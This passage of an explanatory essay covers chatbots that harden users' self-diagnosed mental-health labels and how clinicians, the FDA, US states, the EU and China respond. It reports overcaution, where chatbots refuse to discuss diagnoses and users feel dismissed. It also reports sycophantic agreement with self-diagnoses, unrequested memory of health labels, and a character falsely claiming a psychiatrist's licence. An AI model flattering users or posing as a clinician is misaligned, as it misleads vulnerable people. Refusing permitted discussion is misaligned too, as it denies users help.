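Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os want clinicians to write diagnoses "in pencil". A clinician might tell a patient that ADHD is the best explanation so far, name what would count against it, and set a date to review it. The clinician could tell the invented user that ADHD fits some of her history, but that they will reconsider if her attention recovers once she sleeps properly. But employers, insurers and universities often want a definite answer, and some patients hear "provisional" as "I don't believe you." A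 patient with well-documented symptoms since childhood also doesn't need her doctor to reopen the question every year.

The hardest case is the patient who arrives already convinced she has ADHD. Telling her "You shouldn't believe what ChatGPT tells you" criticizes her judgment without addressing her problem. A better start might be, "You've noticed a real difficulty, and ADHD is one of the things that could cause it. Let's find out." This accepts her distress without accepting the explanation. Before the assessment, the clinician can ask what result would change her mind, since asking afterwards will sound like arguing with her.

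If a clinician concludes that a patient's self-label doesn't fit, the patient also needs to hear what does explain her difficulty and what can help. A patient who leaves with a treatment plan for her insomnia has less reason to go "diagnosis shopping" than one who is only told no. She may also ask the chatbot whether the clinician was wrong, and a sycophantic chatbot may agree with her. Warning her about this in advance could help.

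These suggestions rest more on clinical common sense than on testing. Kahlon and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed responses to harmful chatbot use, from educating patients to restricting use, are based on expert opinion, and that nobody has shown they improve psychiatric outcomes.

### When caution does harm

The main objection to these safeguards is that many people who suspect they have a condition are right. Some have spent decades hearing that they are lazy or oversensitive, and may feel taken seriously for the first time when they talk to a chatbot. If it responds with a list of other explanations, they may feel dismissed again, give up on an assessment and go without treatment that would have helped.

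In interviews that Kahlon and colleagues cite, people who used chatbots for emotional support described safety features as disruptive, and some felt rejected at their lowest point. One began to censor what they typed. The interviews concerned protections for people in distress, but users could also learn to censor themselves to avoid cautions about self-labels. If "I wonder if I have ADHD" always brings a lecture, a user may start writing "I have ADHD" to get a useful answer. The software would then save the firmer label, partly because of a safeguard meant to prevent hardening.

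How much caution is worthwhile depends on how the harm of delaying an assessment compares with the harm of becoming wrongly convinced of a diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 people who suspect they have ADHD ask a cautious chatbot about it, and 200 of them have it. Suppose also that the chatbot's caution leads 20 of those 200 to put off an assessment and keeps 240 of the other 800 from becoming wrongly convinced. That caution is worthwhile unless one delayed assessment does more than 12 times as much harm as one mistaken conviction. If it prevents only 40 mistaken convictions, the threshold falls to twice as much harm. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and people may reasonably weigh the harms differently depending on whether they have seen untreated ADHD ruin a career or a mistaken label keep depression from being recognized.

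Some safeguards avoid most of this trade-off. Asking about childhood steers people with ADHD toward an assessment and gives others a reason to consider other explanations. Saving the date and source of a label does not disadvantage people whose label is correct. The trade-off is much worse with blanket caution, such as refusing to discuss diagnoses at all or answering every question with "see a professional", because the chatbot then responds the same way to someone with lifelong symptoms and someone who has had a bad month.

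In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Spec criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns that a model risks paternalism if it decides for itself what someone really wants. The Spec recommends that the model bring up what the user may have overlooked and let her decide. With the invented user, the model would mention the new job once, clearly, and then help her book an assessment if she still wants one.

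A chatbot can also help without settling whether a label is correct. A man who is fairly sure he is autistic, but can't afford an assessment, may ask how to get through a loud office party. The chatbot can suggest earplugs, a quiet corner and an early taxi without questioning his label or adding to it. If he wants it to remember, it can save "identifies as autistic, not assessed, finds loud rooms painful" so that he won't have to explain himself again before the next party.

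## What laws and regulators require

Companies can skip any of these safeguards unless a law requires them, and lawmakers have mostly focused on other dangers, such as chatbots that pose as therapists or miss signs of suicide. Suppose the invented user's chatbot agrees that she probably has ADHD, saves "User has ADHD" and uses the note a month later when she asks about her schedule. The chatbot never claims to be a therapist, and she is never in crisis. A rule helps against hardening only if it covers ordinary exchanges like this one.

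### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

Software is a medical device under US law if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that the agency infers intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A company that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions hasn't offered it for diagnosis, even though the chatbot will discuss users' symptoms.

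This rule might still cover general-purpose chatbots, because the FDA can also infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose that is "neither labeled nor advertised". OpenAI plainly knows that people ask ChatGPT about their mental health. But the FDA would have to choose to make that argument, and it left general-purpose chatbots out of its main meeting on AI and mental health.

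Wellness products have a separate exemption. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA also doesn't intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. On January 6, 2026, it replaced its 2019 guidance on which products qualify. The table lists some of the example claims in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026).

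| Claim | Wellness claim? |
|---|---|
| Improves concentration, problem-solving or multitasking | Yes |
| Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Yes |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with living well with anxiety | Yes |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | No |
| Diagnoses or treats autism | No |

The first row describes the invented user's problem almost exactly. A company could sell her a chatbot to improve her concentration without FDA review, as long as it doesn't promise that the chatbot will diagnose or treat ADHD.

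Under a stricter passage of the guidance, a product loses its wellness status if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. It may tell the user that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a condition in doing so. Applied to a chatbot, this would rule out "That sounds like ADHD" and allow "It's worth talking to a doctor". But the passage is about products that estimate body measurements such as blood pressure, so a chatbot company could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply to conversation. The guidance also isn't legally binding.

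The FDA's test for low risk doesn't suit chatbots well. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses an intervention or technology that may be unsafe without specific controls. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and electrical stimulation of the brain. A regulator could argue that a sycophantic chatbot is also an unsafe technology, but none of those examples involves a harm like a mistaken belief that grows over several weeks.

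### The advisory meeting of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting wouldn't focus on broadly available AI tools. The discussion therefore excluded the kind of chatbot the invented user has.

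The FDA's documents differ slightly on what it had authorized by then. The executive summary states that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorized was for mental health uses. In the minutes, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device center, says only that none used generative AI for mental health conditions. Her claim is safer because the FDA's own list of AI devices includes six aids for diagnosing autism, as Moen (2026) points out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, published on an app company's website.

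Outside speakers raised sycophancy at the meeting. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, called it one of two major weaknesses of language models, along with poor metacognition, meaning that models often fail to detect when a question is impossible to answer and reply confidently anyway. The combination could be bad for the invented user, whose chatbot may agree with her and also fail to detect that it has no information about her childhood. The committee's own list of risks for a prescription therapy chatbot included missed warning signs, made-up advice, bias, loss of privacy and dependence, but the minutes don't record excessive agreement as one of the committee's findings.

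The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical nonprescription chatbot that would diagnose and treat depression in people who had never seen a clinician, which was the closest the committee came to her situation. Members considered this much riskier than the prescription version, and a chatbot that diagnosed several mood-related conditions riskier still. Diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which are "tasks current AI systems cannot reliably perform", according to the minutes. Before the FDA authorized such a product, members would want close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven methods for ruling out other conditions, extensive randomized trials, and a way for the software to stop when it is uncertain.

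A chatbot that met these conditions would probably harden few self-labels, because it would have to consider the new job and the poor sleep before it mentioned ADHD. But the conditions would apply only to companies seeking permission to sell a diagnostic product, and a general-purpose chatbot can give the same answer without that permission.

Some speakers objected to this boundary. Diana Zuckerman, president of the nonprofit NCHR, called the distinction between wellness tools and devices flawed, because the categories overlap and a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that current policy already deals with the main risks of such products. He has a commercial interest in that view, though Ash repeatedly tells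 users that it can't diagnose them.

### What the FDA has done since

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy, according to the agency's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

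The FDA's discussion paper proposes to rate risk on two scales: how much the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the paper doesn't address whether a particular function counts as a device. For a general-purpose chatbot, that is the most important question.

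Even if the invented user's chatbot were a medical device, these scales might rate her exchange as low risk. "That sounds like ADHD" only gives her information, and believing it for one evening does little harm. Hardening can come from many such replies and from a stored note, so assessing one wrong output at a time could miss it. The FDA could still address repeated use through its rules for monitoring products after release, and the paper also invites comments on those rules.

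Binding policy may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, companies have to learn what the agency wants from the products it authorizes, and they have no examples yet in this area. As of September 29, 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorizations, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026).

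The FDA is also experimenting with lighter rules. In its TEMPO pilot, the agency may choose not to enforce some requirements for digital health devices it hasn't yet authorized, including behavioral health products. The pilot covers clinician-supervised treatment and is limited to ten manufacturers in each of four areas, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. Unlike the invented user, a patient in the pilot would have a clinician to ask about a self-label.

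### State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

States have acted faster than the FDA. In the first three months of 2026, 36 states introduced more than 70 chatbot bills (Lopopolo, *U.S. states are all over the map*, 2026). The table lists some of the laws that passed, with dates from that article and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| State | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
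| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | Signed March 2025 |
| Nevada | No chatbots built to provide mental health care | Signed June 2025 |
| Illinois | No AI therapy without a licensed professional | Signed August 2025 |
| New York | Companion chatbots must give reminders that they are AI and respond to signs of self-harm | In force November 2025 |
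| California (SB 243) | Similar duties for companion chatbots, with extra protection for minors | In force January 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI may not present itself as a licensed mental health professional | In force July 2026 |
| Oregon, Washington | Disclosure and protection of minors for companion chatbots | In force January 2027 |

**Bans on AI therapy.** The Illinois law has the broadest wording. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals and defines it as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Read literally, this could include a chatbot that confirms a user's self-diagnosis of ADHD. But the law exempts self-help products that aren't presented as therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot. Nevada's ban applies to systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a person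 provided it. That wording is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers questions on many subjects, including autism.

Both laws would affect a product that calls itself an AI therapist, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. The laws might prevent some hardening of self-labels by removing products that people would trust as clinicians.

**Rules for mental health chatbots.** Utah's definition covers a chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A company can't avoid this definition just by leaving out the word "therapy", so it is more likely than Nevada's to cover a chatbot that people use as a therapist.

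Under the duties that follow, that chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, and its maker couldn't sell the user's health details or use her messages to choose which advertisements to show her. But the chatbot could still use "User has ADHD" in its own advice to her, so these duties wouldn't stop it from hardening her self-label.

**Bans on posing as a professional.** California's AB 489 forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from "a natural person in the possession of the appropriate license". Tennessee's law has a similar aim. These laws are well suited to the therapist characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested, and a fake license surely makes a diagnosis more convincing. But they still allow a chatbot to reply, "I'm not a doctor, but this really does sound like ADHD."

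New York and California laws define companion chatbots partly by memory. New York's definition includes "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions", along with asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and are "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Both legislatures evidently saw that memory can change how a chatbot affects people.

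New York's law on companion chatbots covers disclosure and crises, not what the chatbot remembers. The chatbot has to remind users every three hours that it isn't human, and refer anyone who shows signs of self-harm to a crisis service. The state can fine companies up to $15,000 a day for violations. A calm question about ADHD doesn't trigger the crisis rule, and the conversation will probably end before the three-hour reminder is due.

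Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may do little to reduce the influence of its agreement. In Cheng's experiments, telling participants that a reply came from a person didn't significantly change how much it swayed them, so people seem to be persuaded by a chatbot even when they know what it is. At the FDA meeting, committee member Tom Maddox also argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems.

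Oregon's law has stronger enforcement because users can sue for $1,000 per violation without waiting for the state to act. But they have to show that the company violated one of the law's requirements, such as disclosing that the chatbot is AI. That would be hard for a user whose chatbot made this disclosure and then repeatedly agreed with her self-label.

Federal policy could still weaken these laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a proposal for Congress to override many of them, with an exception for child safety. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress can cancel a state law, so the order can't do so by itself. If Congress followed the order's outline, protections for adults like the invented user would be more likely to be overridden than those for minors.

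### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators can also use older laws that don't mention AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license. According to Lopopolo, a state investigator posing as a patient talked to a character called "Emilie", which presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a license number the state considers invalid and offered to assess whether medication might help. The state wants a court to stop the company from running such characters as medical providers. Texas has been investigating Character.AI and Meta since August 2025 over whether they marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Neither a lawsuit nor an investigation establishes that a company did anything wrong.

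In a December 2025 letter to major AI companies, more than 40 state and territorial attorneys general expressed alarm about chatbots that flatter users into delusions. Their concern is close to the one about self-labels, but the letter imposes no duties, and its main examples are far more extreme than a mistaken belief about ADHD.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the states won on the claims about delusions, OpenAI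 would have a strong reason to make ChatGPT less agreeable in general, which would also help the invented user.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to describe how they check for harm to children and handle users' conversations, according to Lopopolo. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. The commission hasn't announced any findings about self-labels.

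Still, the FTC could use its general powers against parts of the problem. It can act against deceptive practices, which are claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. OpenAI's help page described saved memories as details that users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but two studies of real users found that about 95 percent of entries were saved without such a request. A mismatch like this might interest the FTC, although OpenAI could reply that its other pages explain automatic saving.

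The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Hardening would be difficult to pursue this way because no one has measured how often it happens, and the company would point out that users can turn memory off.

### Europe, Britain and China

European device law has much the same gap as American law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer says it is for, and the preamble excludes "software intended for life-style and well-being purposes". Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also starts from the intended purpose. A general-purpose chatbot that agrees with a user's guess is therefore unlikely to become a medical device in Britain or the EU.

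The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious. It also bans AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. This ban would be hard to apply to the invented user's exchange, because sycophancy usually comes from training on users' approval rather than from a plan to deceive them.

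Data protection law applies much more directly because it covers the stored note. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, including data about mental health. In a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders, the EU's highest court held that an order can count as health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. By the same reasoning, the note "User has ADHD" would very likely count as health data even if it began as a guess. The company would then need the user's explicit consent to store it, or one of a short list of other justifications.

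The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If the invented user lived in Dublin, she could ask for a copy of what the chatbot had stored about her, find "User has ADHD" and demand a correction. She would also have the right to complete the record with a supplementary statement, which could note that she had been unsure and when she mentioned ADHD. Britain kept these rights after it left the EU.

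This GDPR rule fits a remembered self-label better than the other rules here, but the invented user has to notice the mistake first, as she does with ChatGPT's own memory controls. Zaman and Hoque also couldn't find memory entries in ChatGPT's current data export, so a request might not show her the note. The GDPR also doesn't stop the chatbot from agreeing with her in the first place.

Some American states give people similar rights. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, for example, covers health information that a company has inferred and lets people have it deleted. Deleting the label would stop the chatbot from using it, but the user would also lose the record of when and why she first wondered whether it applied to her.

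In December 2025, China's internet regulator addressed the relationship between user and chatbot more directly, publishing draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them delete their chat histories. The draft would also prohibit manipulating or misleading users into unreasonable decisions. That could conceivably cover a chatbot that talks a user into a diagnosis, but the case is much weaker if the chatbot only agrees with a guess the user raised. One drawback of the rules is that companies can only watch for dependence by monitoring what people say about their feelings.

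### Whether bans push people toward worse products

Bans on AI therapy could remove help from people who have no alternative. According to the FDA's executive summary, 57.8 million American adults have diagnosed mental illnesses, and many don't get consistent treatment. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the agency's advisers agreed a therapy chatbot could give people earlier and broader access to care, especially in rural areas. For someone facing a two-year wait, a careful chatbot may be better than nothing.

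A ban may also remove the wrong products, because a company that openly offers therapy is the easiest target, while a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim stays available. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the committee that experts had written the chatbot's training material by hand and that people had monitored its messages during the trial. He warned against rigid or prescription-only rules and urged the FDA to support systems built for the purpose. The ban also gives companies a reason to change their wording instead of their product, for example by calling an AI therapist a self-help companion.

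The effect of banning specialized therapy chatbots depends on where their users go next. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a self-label with a specialized chatbot, which hardens the label in 5 percent of cases, while a general-purpose chatbot would do so in 15 percent. The specialized chatbot leaves 50 people with hardened labels. If a ban removes it and 600 of its users switch to the general-purpose chatbot, 90 people end up with hardened labels. In this example, the ban reduces the number only if fewer than a third of users switch. It also removes any benefit the specialized chatbot provided to the 950 people whose labels it didn't harden.

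These rates are invented, and the specialized product might not be safer. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the committee that the FDA had cleared earlier digital devices on limited evidence. He also worried that companies could use an authorization to fight compensation claims from people they had harmed. Some people who lose access to an app might see a clinician instead. A state could therefore be right to ban untested AI therapists, but it should check whether their former users have found better help or just switched to a different app.

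This objection mostly doesn't apply to bans on false credentials. A user who likes talking to a character can keep doing so after it stops claiming to be a psychiatrist, and she has one less bad reason to believe its diagnosis.

Rules about stored health information also take very little away from users. A state could require companies to save a diagnosis with its source and the user's doubts about it, and to let the user correct the note. People with a correct self-label would still get advice that takes it into account. Such a rule wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering someone in its first reply. That is much harder to forbid by law because many users who suspect they have ADHD are right. It might be more workable to require companies to test whether their chatbots' answers depend on the user's history and to publish the results.
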